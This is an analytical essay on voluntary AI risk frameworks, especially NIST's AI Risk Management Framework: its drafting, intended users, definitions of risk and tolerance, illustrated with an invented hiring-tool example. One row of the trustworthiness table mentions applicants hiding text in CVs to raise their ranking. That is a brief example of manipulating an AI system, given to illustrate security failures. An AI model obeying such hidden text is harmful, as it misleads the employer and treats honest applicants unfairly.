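# Voluntary Risk Management Frameworks for AI: Whom They Serve, Which Risks They Cover and How They Define Risk

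## What a voluntary AI risk framework is and the choices its authors make

A voluntary AI risk framework is a published guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. No law requires organisations to follow it. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies all write such frameworks. A typical framework contains a shared vocabulary, a list of activities (identifying what could go wrong, measuring it and deciding what to do about it) and advice on who in an organisation should carry them out. One widely used example is the AI Risk Management Framework (the "NIST framework"). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, published it in January 2023. Tabassi (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, describes it as voluntary, independent of any sector or use, and suitable for organisations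 of all sizes.

A company that ignores a voluntary framework breaks no law, but the framework can still have legal effects. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) recounts that Colorado's original AI Act let a company base a legal defence on the NIST framework. Colorado repealed and replaced that statute in 2026. A customer can also write a voluntary framework into a contract. Because the same wording can gain legal force in these ways, authors have reason to draft a voluntary text almost as carefully as a binding one.

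Certifiable standards are closely related to voluntary frameworks. ISO/IEC 42001, from two international standards bodies, is a management system standard, which means it covers an organisation's policies and processes. Adopting it is usually voluntary too, and an outside auditor can certify the organisation against it. Certification does not guarantee that a particular model is safe, since current AI standards deal almost exclusively with process, as *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out.

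A company policy, finally, is a document that a firm writes for itself. Several developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) have published policies for severe risks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these the most detailed form of voluntary organisational risk management in use. Firms can change these policies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic, whose policy once listed cyber attacks as a danger for which the company had yet to set a threshold. Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026 without having set one. Here too, the law has begun to impose requirements. California and New York now require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, which their statutes define as risks of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than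 a billion dollars of damage.

### Audience, scope and the meaning of "risk"

Whoever writes a voluntary framework has to settle who should use it, what it covers, and what "risk" means in it.

The possible users of a framework know and control different things. A developer builds or trains an AI model or system. A deployer uses a system, often one built by somebody else. Evaluators test systems, sometimes from inside the developer's own organisation. Affected people are those whom a system may harm or help, whether or not they use it. According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), developers often have no information about how others will use their system, and deployers may not recognise that their own use carries risks the developer never saw. A deployer can therefore follow an instruction to track harm among the people a system judges, and a developer can follow one to screen the training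 data, but neither can mostly follow the other's.

The groups also overlap. A firm that buys a frontier model, trains it further on its own records and sells the result is a customer of one company and a developer to the next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds little guidance on where responsibility should pass between firms in such a chain. Affected people are probably the hardest group to write for. For self-driving cars, one engineering standard that the paper cites lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates among the interested parties, none of whom can retrain the car's AI system. A framework's authors can ask deployers to inform and consult such people, but methods for doing this systematically remain scarce and little used.

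Setting a framework's scope means choosing which harms, which systems (all AI software, or only the most capable models) and which stages of a system's life (from planning to years of use) it covers. A framework that starts at public release misses the period when a company runs its newest model only among its own staff. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about decisions on this internal use than about releases. The *International AI Safety Report* names unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery as prominent risks that company policies emphasize less.

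Even frameworks that cover the same harms may sort them differently. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a comparison of 18 frameworks, found four arrangements: by what can go wrong, by the stage at which problems appear, by where the risk originates, and by ethical principle. Auditors do best with a list of things that can go wrong, while developers do best with one that follows their workflow, so authors who haven't decided on an audience will struggle to choose an arrangement.

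### Likelihood, severity and what remains

Most frameworks define risk as some combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be, though the official wordings of NIST and ISO differ in ways that matter later. The simplest version multiplies the two. For example, a 1 in 10 chance each year of an accident that injures 50 people gives 5 expected injuries a year (the long-run average).

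Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, break risk into three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. They also separate risk from hazard, which is a source of danger. The ocean, for example, is a hazard. Crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk, but crossing it in the liner *Queen Elizabeth* is a small one because the ship is a safeguard. Adding safeguards reduces the risk but never eliminates it.

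Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. If an employer has people review a hiring tool's decisions, and they catch nine in ten wrongful rejections, the remaining one in ten is residual risk. The rejected applicant bears it, although the employer chose the safeguard.

Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation or a society is ready to accept in pursuit of its aims. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable zones. The upper limit of the tolerable zone is a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for a worker, and of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk. Whoever creates a tolerable risk must still keep it as low as is reasonably practicable. US aviation is far stricter, with a limit of one in a billion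 per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing, according to Ziosi and colleagues. No major jurisdiction had publicly settled on an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI by April 2026, according to *Bounding the Black Box*. Where no rule or guideline exists, NIST leaves each organisation to define a reasonable tolerance.

Kaplan and Garrick would object to any fixed limit on risk. They argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because people accept a risk as part of an option that also has costs and benefits, and a much larger risk can be acceptable if it comes with enough benefit. This seems right when the person deciding is also the one in danger. But a company that deploys AI collects much of the benefit while strangers bear much of the risk. That is a good reason for a ceiling like HSE's, above which benefits normally can't justify a risk.

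### An invented example: a hiring tool and a disaster

The following case is invented. An employer screens job applicants with a tool that runs on a frontier model. The tool wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants a year, almost for certain. The underlying model also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of harming 10 million people in some disaster. Multiplying gives:

- hiring errors: 1 × 1,000 = 1,000 expected victims a year
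- disaster: 1/10,000 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 expected victims a year

By the formula these are the same size, and they have almost nothing else in common. The hiring errors arrive every year, so the employer can count them and work on them. The disaster harms nobody in 9,999 years out of 10,000 and ten million people in the remaining one; there is no year in which it harms a thousand. The employer can do next to nothing about it. The developer, who perhaps could, never meets the rejected applicants. (The count also treats a lost job and a lost life as one victim each. Weighting them would help, but then somebody has to say how many rejections equal a death.)

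Kaplan and Garrick call the phrase "probability times consequence" misleading for this reason, and prefer "probability *and* consequence", which keeps both visible. Mamuji and Etkin (2019), in *Disaster Risk Analysis Part 2*, use the term "false equivalence". They compare a town that loses 1% of its assets every year with one that has a 1% chance each year of losing everything. The average loss is the same, but the first town can carry on indefinitely, while the second may never recover.

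The example so far assumes that the 1 in 10,000 chance is known. For a disaster that has never happened, that figure would be an estimate, and another competent person might well say 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million.

| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected victims a year | Compared with the hiring errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | ten times as many |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | equal |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | a tenth |
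| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | a hundredth |

People can honestly disagree about the disaster's probability by enough to reverse the ranking. Waiting for evidence won't settle the question soon, because a decade without a disaster is 99% likely even if the annual probability is 1 in 1,000, and 99.999% likely if it is 1 in a million. Averaging doesn't settle it either. Weighting all four rows equally gives a mean of about 2,800 victims a year, which ranks the disaster well above the hiring errors, but nine-tenths of that figure comes from the top row. Anyone who finds that row far-fetched and drops it gets a mean of 370 and the opposite ranking.

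Risk tolerance has the same problem. Suppose the harm is death and the disaster always threatens the same ten million people. Each person's yearly risk is then the probability in the left-hand column. At 1 in 10,000, that risk equals HSE's limit for the public. At 1 in 1,000, it is ten times the limit. Ziosi and colleagues report that Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Whether the model's risk is intolerable or broadly acceptable therefore depends on a single number that nobody can measure.

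Many organisations avoid the number by sorting risks into broad categories, such as "unlikely" and "severe". Mamuji and Etkin surveyed emergency plans that work this way. In Kansas the lowest category covered every probability up to 10% a year, so all four rows of the table would fall into it. Ohio's method could rank an event with little or no probability in the next hundred years no higher than 2 on a scale of 5, whatever its size. The invented disaster would stay at 2 whether it harmed ten million people or a billion.

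Anterola and colleagues want expected harm to be the common measure for AI misuse, because companies' current thresholds differ too much for outsiders to compare. They calculate it by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success, so that an auditor can at least see which assumption to dispute. They worked through a calculation for cyber attacks, using many inputs that they describe as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support a number. Expected harm therefore looks useful for exposing assumptions but unreliable for ranking a rare disaster against an everyday harm. For such a ranking to mean anything, a framework would need to ask organisations to record the range of estimates and the size of the worst case alongside expected harm.

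### Broad enough for everyone or specific enough to act on

One of NIST's original aims, listed in *Appendix D*, was to write the framework in plain language that executives and people outside the AI profession could follow, with enough technical depth for practitioners. A broad framework lets developers, deployers and government officials use the same words for the same things, and it doesn't become outdated when the next model is released.

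The drawback of an all-purpose framework is clearest in risk tolerance. It cannot set one acceptable failure rate, because a rate that suits a hiring tool would be far too high for a power grid. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) objects that an organisation can follow the NIST framework in full and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital. Aviation regulators, by comparison, issue airworthiness certificates. The objection is fair as a description, but it calls for a licence, which a voluntary guide's author has no power to grant or refuse.

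Breadth also makes it easy to comply on paper. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) describes how an organisation can know a framework, map its activities to it and produce the matching documents without changing what it can notice, decide or prevent. The study's test used language models in simulated roles at a consumer lender, so it is better evidence of whether the wording can guide decisions than of what real firms have done. Real companies report on their risk management under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme. *Unmitigated?* (2026) reports that 24 organisations took part in the first round and that reviewers found their answers high-level and hard to compare. Under the scheme's May 2026 version, a company can still describe its whole process without naming one risk it faces.

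A specific document has the reverse problem. A guide for hiring tools could name the rate of wrongful rejections as the thing to measure, specify who measures it, and set the rate at which the employer must switch the tool off, but it wouldn't help the developer with the ten million people to think about. One common compromise is a general framework with profiles, which are companion documents that adapt it to one technology, sector or kind of user. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* (2025) suggests hiring as a subject for a profile. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* goes further and concludes that the field needs several frameworks and should not converge on one. That is plausible given how differently auditors and developers work, but harms can be missed when organizations follow different documents. For example, nobody manages the disaster if the employer reads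 only the hiring profile and the developer's policy doesn't list it.

The main frameworks in use or under revision are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its earlier frameworks for cybersecurity and privacy; ISO's standards for risk in general and for AI; government guidance in Australia and China; AI companies' own frameworks for severe risks; and company pledges, including the 2026 White House accord.

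## Who the NIST AI Risk Management Framework is written for

According to Partnership on AI's *PAI Submits Response to NIST’s Request for Information*, Congress called for the NIST framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which passed in January 2021. The act directed NIST to work with companies and public bodies and to keep the framework voluntary. NIST modelled the drafting process on the one it had used for its earlier cybersecurity and privacy frameworks, publishing a text, inviting comments, holding a workshop and revising.

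The NIST AI Risk Management Framework began on 29 July 2021 with a request for information, a public notice inviting evidence and opinions. NIST already wanted the framework to meet the needs of everyone who designs, develops, uses or evaluates AI systems, in organisations of any size and in any sector (Federal Register, 2021). It first gave respondents three weeks, then extended the deadline to 15 September (NIST, 2021).

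The eight pages of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) followed on 13 December. NIST put six questions to reviewers, one of which was whether it had described the framework's scope and audience appropriately. It proposed three primary audiences:

- people responsible for designing or developing AI systems
- people responsible for using or deploying them
- people responsible for evaluating or governing them

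NIST then added a fourth audience, people who may suffer harm or inequity because of AI systems, and called them a "key motivating factor" in the guidance. That is an odd description of an audience, because it makes these people a reason for the guidance rather than its users. For example, a job applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects is a reason for the tasks such a document gives developers. However, NIST added that all stakeholders should take part in managing risk, and that these might include affected communities, depending on the application.

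The first full draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), dated 17 March, sorted people differently, into four groups. "AI system stakeholders", the framework's primary adopters, were those who commission, fund, buy, build or deploy AI. "Operators and evaluators" were those who run or test AI systems. "External stakeholders" included trade groups, standards bodies and advocacy groups. The draft now placed affected people in the general public, who might "provide the motivation" for the other groups' actions.

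Chris McClean of the consultancy Avanade objected to putting operators and evaluators together, in notes on a copy of the draft. McClean argued that the grouping implied nearly all the risk comes from building a system, when operating surveillance technology or facial recognition can also be dangerous. The grouping also conflicted with the "three lines of defense", a common model that separates the staff who manage a risk, the staff who oversee them and the auditors who check both. The objection seems right, because a police force that scans faces every day shouldn't be in the same category as the people who audit it.

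NIST replaced these groups with a single category of "AI actors" in the second draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework*, dated 18 August 2022. Version 1.0, released on 26 January 2023, kept that category.

### AI actors and the life-cycle figure

NIST took the term "AI actors" from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD defines them as "those who play an active role in the AI system lifecycle". NIST quotes this definition but uses the term more broadly. It also counts affected people, such as a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool, who has no active role in the tool's lifecycle.

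NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) uses a circular figure adapted from the OECD to show how the actors fit together. The outer ring shows the stages of a system's life in order. Inside it are the four "dimensions" of a system that the stages deal with: the context of its application, its data, its model, and the task it performs. At the centre is People & Planet, which represents human rights and society's well-being. A second figure lists typical actors for each stage.

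The table below covers the outer ring first, then the centre. The last column uses the hypothetical hiring tool from the previous section. In this version, a software vendor built the tool on another company's frontier model and sold it to the employer.

| Stage | Dimension | Some of the people involved | In the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | Application context | Domain experts, product managers, lawyers, members of affected communities | Decide whether the tool ranks applicants or only flags incomplete forms |
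| Collect and process data | Data and input | Data scientists, data engineers, data providers | Gather, clean and document past applications |
| Build the model | AI model | Machine-learning experts, developers | Adapt the frontier model to rank applicants |
| Verify and validate | AI model | Testers who did not build the model | Check its rankings on applications it has never processed |
| Deploy | Task and output | System integrators, evaluators, end users | Try it in one department and check it against employment law |
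| Operate and monitor | Application context | Operators, auditors, compliance staff, managers | Count wrongful rejections and handle complaints |
| Use the system or live with its effects | People & Planet | End users, affected people, advocacy groups, researchers | Recruiters read the rankings, and applicants get the job or don't |

Planning and monitoring belong to the same dimension, so the ring ends in the dimension where it began. If the employer finds that the tool keeps rejecting people with career gaps, it has reason to go back and reconsider the tool's purpose.

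NIST modified the OECD's original by broadening the description of the context in which a system operates and giving more prominence to testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). These tasks take place at every stage. At the design stage, testers check the assumptions behind a system. Once it is running, they track incidents and errors, look for unexpected behaviour and support a process for redress. NIST expects people with TEVV expertise to be especially likely to benefit from the framework, and it recommends separating those who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. That largely answers McClean's complaint about the first draft.

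McClean also asked where risk managers, auditors and executives without hands-on involvement fitted into the second draft. Version 1.0 has an entry for them in an appendix, which assigns governance and oversight to management, senior leadership and the board of directors, who have legal authority over the organisation. Another entry covers procurement, which matters for the many organisations that buy AI systems but don't build them.

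The primary audience is the people who do or manage the work in the four dimensions around the centre. The actors at the centre form a separate audience that "informs the primary audience". According to NIST, they can explain the context and effects of a system, supply norms and guidance, set boundaries for its operation, and promote discussion of how to balance competing values. Among these actors, a standards body and perhaps a trade association can set boundaries that companies will respect, but a rejected applicant cannot, and may not even know that a tool made the decision.

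The list of actors may also change. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice on the online edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Version 1.0 lists experts in that field among the people who do design work, so the revision could remove them from the audience.

### What commenters wanted

The many commenters on NIST's 2022 drafts included Google, OpenAI, Northrop Grumman, the job site Indeed, the Recording Industry Association of America and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. Some people felt that NIST should also seek out readers. Englander and Wang (2021) urged it to approach the AI safety research community, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm.

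The sharpest disagreement with NIST was about affected people. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, gathered a group of researchers to answer the concept paper's questions. In *Comments on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework December 2021 Concept Paper*, Baeza-Yates, Chen and colleagues asked for activities that involve affected people directly, including requirements to engage communities in identifying risks. They also asked for procedures for people to question a decision and obtain redress.

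Baeza-Yates and colleagues argued that market forces will often be too weak to make organisations manage the risks their automated decision systems pose to the people affected. Organisations often buy or build these systems to make their own decisions faster, and managing those risks costs money and slows things down. The researchers compared AI with food and medicines, whose dangers consumers can't inspect for themselves and for which governments therefore set standards. If this is right, naming affected people as a motivation does little, because the primary audience may have a stronger motivation to ignore them.

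The second draft gave affected people an "important consultative role". The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, rejected this and wanted affected communities to be key decision-makers throughout a system's life (ACLU, 2022). It also pointed out that the draft's list of people involved in collecting data included data scientists, engineers and socio-cultural analysts, but not the people whom the data came from. It asked for protections that a person could use, such as a way to opt out of automated evaluation without penalty, to correct wrong information and to contest a decision.

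NIST moved only slightly toward the ACLU's position. The audience section of version 1.0 no longer calls the role of affected communities consultative, but the new wording, "informs", gives them little more influence. Members of these communities do appear among the people who may carry out design tasks, which is closer to what the ACLU wanted. But the framework is voluntary, so employers don't have to invite them.

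Sheh, Geappen and Dieteman (2022), in *Response to the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, proposed a more modest use of risk management that might help sooner, which is to make people aware of a system's side effects so that they can protect themselves, whether or not its owner cares to reduce those effects. In their example, an AI system used in lending may give poor credit ratings to members of communities that avoid certain financial transactions for reasons of religion or custom. Some minority groups have set up their own financial enterprises for people whom such systems shut out, but they can only do this if they know about the problem.

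Version 1.0 falls short even of this. In it, NIST says that residual risk (what remains after safeguards) directly affects end users or affected people, and that documenting it will inform end users. In the hiring case, the end users are the recruiters, so the documentation would inform them and not the applicant, who carries the risk.

Companies worried more about how to divide work between developers and deployers. Microsoft told NIST in 2021 that developers should cooperate with deployers, that the right split of responsibilities would differ from one use to the next, and that reflecting this would be "a key challenge" for the framework. IBM noted that some risks appear so far downstream that a developer can hardly manage them early on. IBM also distinguished developers, deployers and "end-users", by which it meant the people who oversee and monitor a system, whereas NIST means the people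 who use one. This difference is a fair argument for NIST's long appendix of definitions. Microsoft welcomed those definitions in its comments on the second draft.

BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Salesforce, liked the framework's overall design. But in its response to the concept paper, BSA (2022) warned that the abstract discussion of risk could obscure the framework's usefulness for real problems, and asked for worked examples of organisations handling specific risks. It later said that the first draft offered "little guidance to vendors of general-purpose AI systems", who may know little about how customers use their products.

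NIST considered small organisations in every round, but mostly left their needs to be addressed later. In 2021 it promised that the framework would scale to organisations of any size. In the first draft it noted that small and medium-sized organisations face different challenges from large ones. With the second draft it asked whether its companion guidance was practical for organisations of different sizes, and invited outsiders to contribute advice for smaller ones. Version 1.0 has one sentence on the subject, which repeats the point about different challenges.

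A ten-person firm that buys the hiring tool has no human-factors expert or auditor, and one office manager may be responsible for most of the duties in the table above. NIST had anticipated something like this in the concept paper, where it was neutral on whether an organisation divides the duties or gives them all to one person. But one person can't check her own work independently, so a small developer can't follow the advice to separate builders from checkers unless it pays somebody outside.

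### Shared responsibility

One objection to the framework is that it is written for everyone and so assigns duties to no one. Some wording in version 1.0 supports this. Deciding whether AI is an appropriate tool for a given purpose is "the joint responsibility of all AI actors", and all the actors involved share responsibility for making a system trustworthy. Each actor may then leave the work to the others.

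The framework's appendix assigns tasks to groups of actors, so the objection that it assigns none is wrong if taken literally. Design actors are responsible for planning and data collection, so that the system is lawful and fit for its purpose. Development actors are responsible for building the model, and deployment actors for deciding how to use the system in its setting. A manager within a single company could quickly name the people responsible for each task.

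Assigning tasks is harder when several companies share the work, as three do in the hiring example, because the figure doesn't mark the boundaries between companies. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects applicants with foreign qualifications. Monitoring the results seems to be the employer's task, since it operates the system, but it sees only a few hundred applicants, perhaps too few to reveal the pattern. The vendor could pool results from all its customers if they agreed to share them. The developer of the frontier model may have caused the fault in training, but doesn't know that anyone uses the model for hiring. Each of the three can read the appendix in good faith and conclude that another company is better placed to act.

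Baeza-Yates and colleagues had this problem in mind when they wrote of "diffused responsibility". Developers commonly reuse training data and models from other settings, including settings for which nobody designed them. The researchers wanted NIST to require organisations to validate any component they acquire. That would at least give the vendor a definite duty towards the frontier model, and the employer one towards the tool. (NIST couldn't have required it of anyone in a voluntary document, but it could have written it as a plain expectation.)

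NIST and the companies have three replies. One is that the right division of work varies from case to case, so a fixed one would often be wrong. For example, an employer that has heavily customised the tool should be responsible for more than an employer that uses it as delivered. BSA took this view in its comments on the first draft, asking NIST to explain that responsibility is often shared but to avoid "drawing any bright lines". After the second draft, BSA still asked for more on the subject, including cases where several business units split the work.

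The argument for flexibility is sound, though it also suits BSA's members, who sell software to deployers and could be disadvantaged by a fixed rule. It shows that NIST shouldn't dictate the division of responsibilities, but it doesn't justify the parties leaving that division unsettled. An organisation can define its own staff's roles under Govern, one of the framework's four functions (the others are Map, Measure and Manage), but the employer and the vendor need a contract to settle who counts wrongful rejections across several companies.

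Another reply is the Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for carrying out the framework. NIST (2022) released a draft Playbook alongside the second draft of the framework, covering Govern and Map, and promised the other two functions later. The Playbook addresses the complaint that readers are left with abstractions, but it does less to address the complaint about duties, because organisations choose from it according to their needs and interests. Sheh and colleagues wanted dated, downloadable versions and an editable checklist, so that users could record their progress and others could cite a specific version.

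The third reply, and probably the best, is that profiles can adapt the framework to a sector or technology. A profile for hiring, for example, could name the employer and the vendor and assign tasks to each. But someone would have to write it, and both would have to adopt it. NIST acknowledges in version 1.0 that organisations need proper accountability, roles and incentives, and that using the framework alone won't provide them.

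### Who actually uses it

There is much less evidence that people use the framework than that they are interested in it. NIST doesn't certify anyone against the framework, so there is no register of certified users. The lists of commenters show that large companies, hospitals, defence contractors and campaigners read the drafts, but a company can comment on a draft and never read the final text. If NIST had hosted the checklist that Sheh and colleagues proposed, it might have learned which parts people use and where they give up.

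*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* sketches how organisations divide work on AI risk. Risk and engineering teams may use the NIST framework for internal processes, while security and compliance teams pursue ISO/IEC 42001 and lawyers deal with the European Union's AI Act, a binding law. These teams often end up with separate inventories and risk registers for the same systems. The paper also reports that US agencies and government purchasers increasingly treat the NIST framework as an expected baseline. This is plausible, but it is based on documents and practitioners' analyses rather than a count of firms, so it doesn't show what share of companies use the framework.

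If the picture is accurate, the readers are a narrower group than the figure suggests, mostly specialists inside organisations that build, buy or sell AI. This is roughly the concept paper's primary audience. A supplier that adopts the framework because a government customer expects it is also writing for that customer's purchasing department rather than for the reader NIST imagined.

### Courts and regulators as readers

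In September 2022, Sheh and colleagues already expected government agencies, trade standards bodies and insurers to adopt parts of the framework and impose them on others, "rightly or wrongly", even though NIST described it as voluntary. They asked NIST to adjust the audience section accordingly or to write a separate document for such organisations. In its note on the second draft, *NIST Releases New Draft of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework for Comment*, the law firm Faegre Drinker pointed out that earlier NIST frameworks had already served as a basis for state and federal rules, including New York's 2017 cybersecurity regulation for financial firms.

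Colorado's 2024 AI Act, since repealed, gave companies an affirmative defence, which the accused party has to prove. A company could use this defence if it had found and fixed a violation itself and otherwise complied with the latest version of a recognised framework, such as the NIST AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

Texas has a similar provision in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can defend itself if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's profile for generative AI, or with another recognised framework. The state's attorney general, who enforces the act, and any judge who hears the case therefore also become readers of NIST's text.

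These readers need to know whether an organisation has complied with the framework, which NIST did not write it to answer. In the first draft NIST stated that the framework was not a checklist and that nobody should use it to certify an AI system. In the second it added that the framework "is not a compliance mechanism". Version 1.0 is a catalogue of outcomes from which organisations choose, so it is not clear how a judge would tell whether an employer had complied with it. The word "substantially" in the Texas act leaves the judge to decide how much of the catalogue is enough. Companies will presumably offer documents as evidence.

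A defence of this kind still benefits the public if it makes companies look for their own violations, which both states required. It also gives NIST some influence over state law. The Texas act refers to the most recent version of the profile, so NIST can change what counts as a defence there by revising the profile, without a vote in the Texas legislature.

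## Which risks the NIST framework covers and how it defines risk

Version 1.0 of the NIST framework defines risk as a "composite measure" of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. NIST took the idea that consequences can be positive, negative or both from ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risks of any kind. For bad events, it describes risk as a function of the harm an event would cause and the likelihood that it will happen, wording adapted from Circular A-130, the White House budget office's policy on how federal agencies manage information.

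NIST's definition does not specify how to combine likelihood and harm, so two organisations could both apply it correctly and rank the same risks differently. An organisation that multiplies likelihood by harm would rate the hiring errors and the disaster in the earlier invented example as equal, while one that gives extra weight to very large harms would put the disaster first.

Most people use "risk" only for bad outcomes. In the concept paper, NIST explained that it wanted a broader definition to match the goal of using AI to achieve good outcomes, and it suggested that an organisation might also weigh what it would lose by not using AI. Industry approved of the broader definition. ITI, a trade association for technology companies, noted that the first draft recognised positive risks, as ISO's vocabulary does. Amazon Web Services asked NIST to highlight that AI systems can have positive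 impacts with proper controls, and NIST added a sentence to that effect in version 1.0.

The two-sided definition is awkward to use. In version 1.0, NIST had to add "negative" in several places where the second draft had only "risk". For example, a warning about trying to eliminate risk entirely became a warning about trying to eliminate "negative risk".

A bigger difficulty is that the benefits and harms of an AI system often go to different people. The hiring tool saves the employer money but denies some applicants a job. NIST wants organisations to record the likelihood and size of each impact, beneficial or harmful, which keeps benefits and harms separate. But it also wants them to weigh relative risks, costs and benefits when deciding whether to deploy. Nothing in version 1.0 stops an employer from subtracting the applicants' losses from its own savings and reporting a net benefit.

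### Harms to people, organisations and ecosystems

NIST gives examples of harm in a figure with three headings:

- people: loss of rights, safety or economic opportunity for individuals, discrimination against groups, and damage to society such as weaker democratic participation
- organisations: disrupted operations, security breaches, lost money and damaged reputations
- ecosystems: damage to the natural environment, and to connected systems such as global finance and supply chains

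NIST added environmental harms in the second draft, a change that UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) welcomed.

The figure is broad enough to include almost any harm from an AI system, but it has no scale of severity. One applicant's lost job and ten million deaths both count as harm to people. The figure also doesn't separate accidents from deliberate misuse, although a company would guard against them differently. It lists harm to the organisation alongside harm to everyone else, so an employer could work through all three headings, decide that its most pressing risk is a lawsuit from rejected applicants, and respond by making rejections harder to challenge.

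### Trustworthiness in place of a list of hazards

NIST devotes far more of version 1.0 to seven characteristics of trustworthy AI than to the harms. The last column of this table applies each characteristic to the hiring tool.

| Characteristic | Meaning | A failure in the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does what its intended use requires, consistently and over time | High-ranked applicants do the job no better than low-ranked ones |
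| Safe | Under defined conditions, it doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment | It recommends unqualified crane operators |
| Secure and resilient | It resists attacks and recovers from unexpected events | Applicants raise their rank by hiding text in their CVs |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs | Applicants don't know that a tool ranked them |
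| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it works and what its outputs mean | A recruiter can't tell why an applicant got a low score |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's autonomy, identity and dignity | It infers from a career gap that an applicant has been ill |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users deal with harmful bias and discrimination | It marks down foreign qualifications |

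NIST warns that neglecting these characteristics can make bad consequences both more likely and larger. In this framing, a risk comes from something missing in the system or in the way people run it, whereas a list of hazards would start from events, such as a criminal using a model to plan a cyber attack, and work back to what might prevent them.

NIST's approach lets a developer test whether a model is accurate or secure before knowing who will buy it. The characteristics also go out of date more slowly than a list of hazards would, because security, for example, still applies after attackers invent a new method.

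But a system can have most of these characteristics and still do great harm. Suppose a government uses face recognition to find dissidents. The system could be accurate, well defended against hackers, easy to explain and equally good at recognising every ethnic group. Correcting any bias would help the government find more dissidents. NIST partly addresses this problem by saying that everyone involved should first ask whether AI is an appropriate tool for the purpose. Still, an organisation that uses the seven characteristics as its list of risks will tend to overlook harms that come from a system working well.

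Several commenters proposed more characteristics to fill this gap. GovAI, a research nonprofit in Oxford, suggested one for misuse and abuse. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on reducing large risks from technology, proposed "generality" in its *Response to the request for Information*. It argued that a system that can do many things has less predictable uses and so needs more thorough testing. It also wanted NIST to consider "loyalty", meaning openness about whose interests a system serves. NIST adopted none of these as a characteristic, but it added the words "abuse or misuse" to its description of security, as UC Berkeley had recommended.

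However, the second draft's definition of safety included not causing "physical or psychological harm", and NIST replaced it in version 1.0 with a shorter definition that omits those words. The word "health" in the new definition might still cover psychological harm, but a developer of a companion chatbot could now read the safety section without thinking of it.

### Where an organisation decides what to cover

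The framework has four functions. Under Govern, an organisation sets its policies and responsibilities. Under Map, it works out what a system is for and whom it may affect. Under Measure, it tests and tracks the risks it has found, and under Manage it ranks them and responds.

An organisation settles most questions of scope under Map. NIST says it should record a system's intended purposes, users and setting, along with the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, and then make a first decision about whether to go ahead. NIST also asks organisations to watch for risks they didn't foresee, but in practice an organisation probably won't test for a harm under Measure or budget for it under Manage if nobody recorded it under Map.

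The list of risks gets shorter at each later step. In the first draft, NIST wanted organisations to plan responses to all the risks they had listed. In the second, it narrowed both measurement and response to "the most significant risks". UC Berkeley objected that an organisation may find it cheap to fix several smaller risks together, and should at least decide what to do about each one. NIST partly agreed. In version 1.0, measurement starts with the most significant risks, and organisations document any that they won't or can't measure. They need to plan responses only to high-priority risks.

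Analysts can easily overlook a rare disaster when they prioritize risks. NIST suggests estimating likelihood from expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports, outside feedback or other data. The hiring tool produces complaints every month, so its errors are documented. A disaster that has never happened has no incident reports, and an analyst who relies on them would rate it unlikely and give it a low priority.

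The tests under Measure also follow the trustworthiness characteristics closely. Measure has entries for validity, safety, security, transparency, explanation, privacy and fairness, plus one for the environmental impact of training and running models, but none specifically for misuse. NIST lets organisations choose among the entries according to their resources, so an organisation can narrow the scope further without departing from the framework.

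### No prescribed risk tolerance

NIST leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance. In its section on framing risk, it explains that the acceptable level of risk depends heavily on the application, that laws and industry norms influence it, and that it will change as AI systems and norms do. A fixed limit would also have been hard to defend in a document meant for any legal system. NIST admits that a risk management framework may not yet be "readily applicable" in contexts where people haven't resolved how to specify a tolerance.

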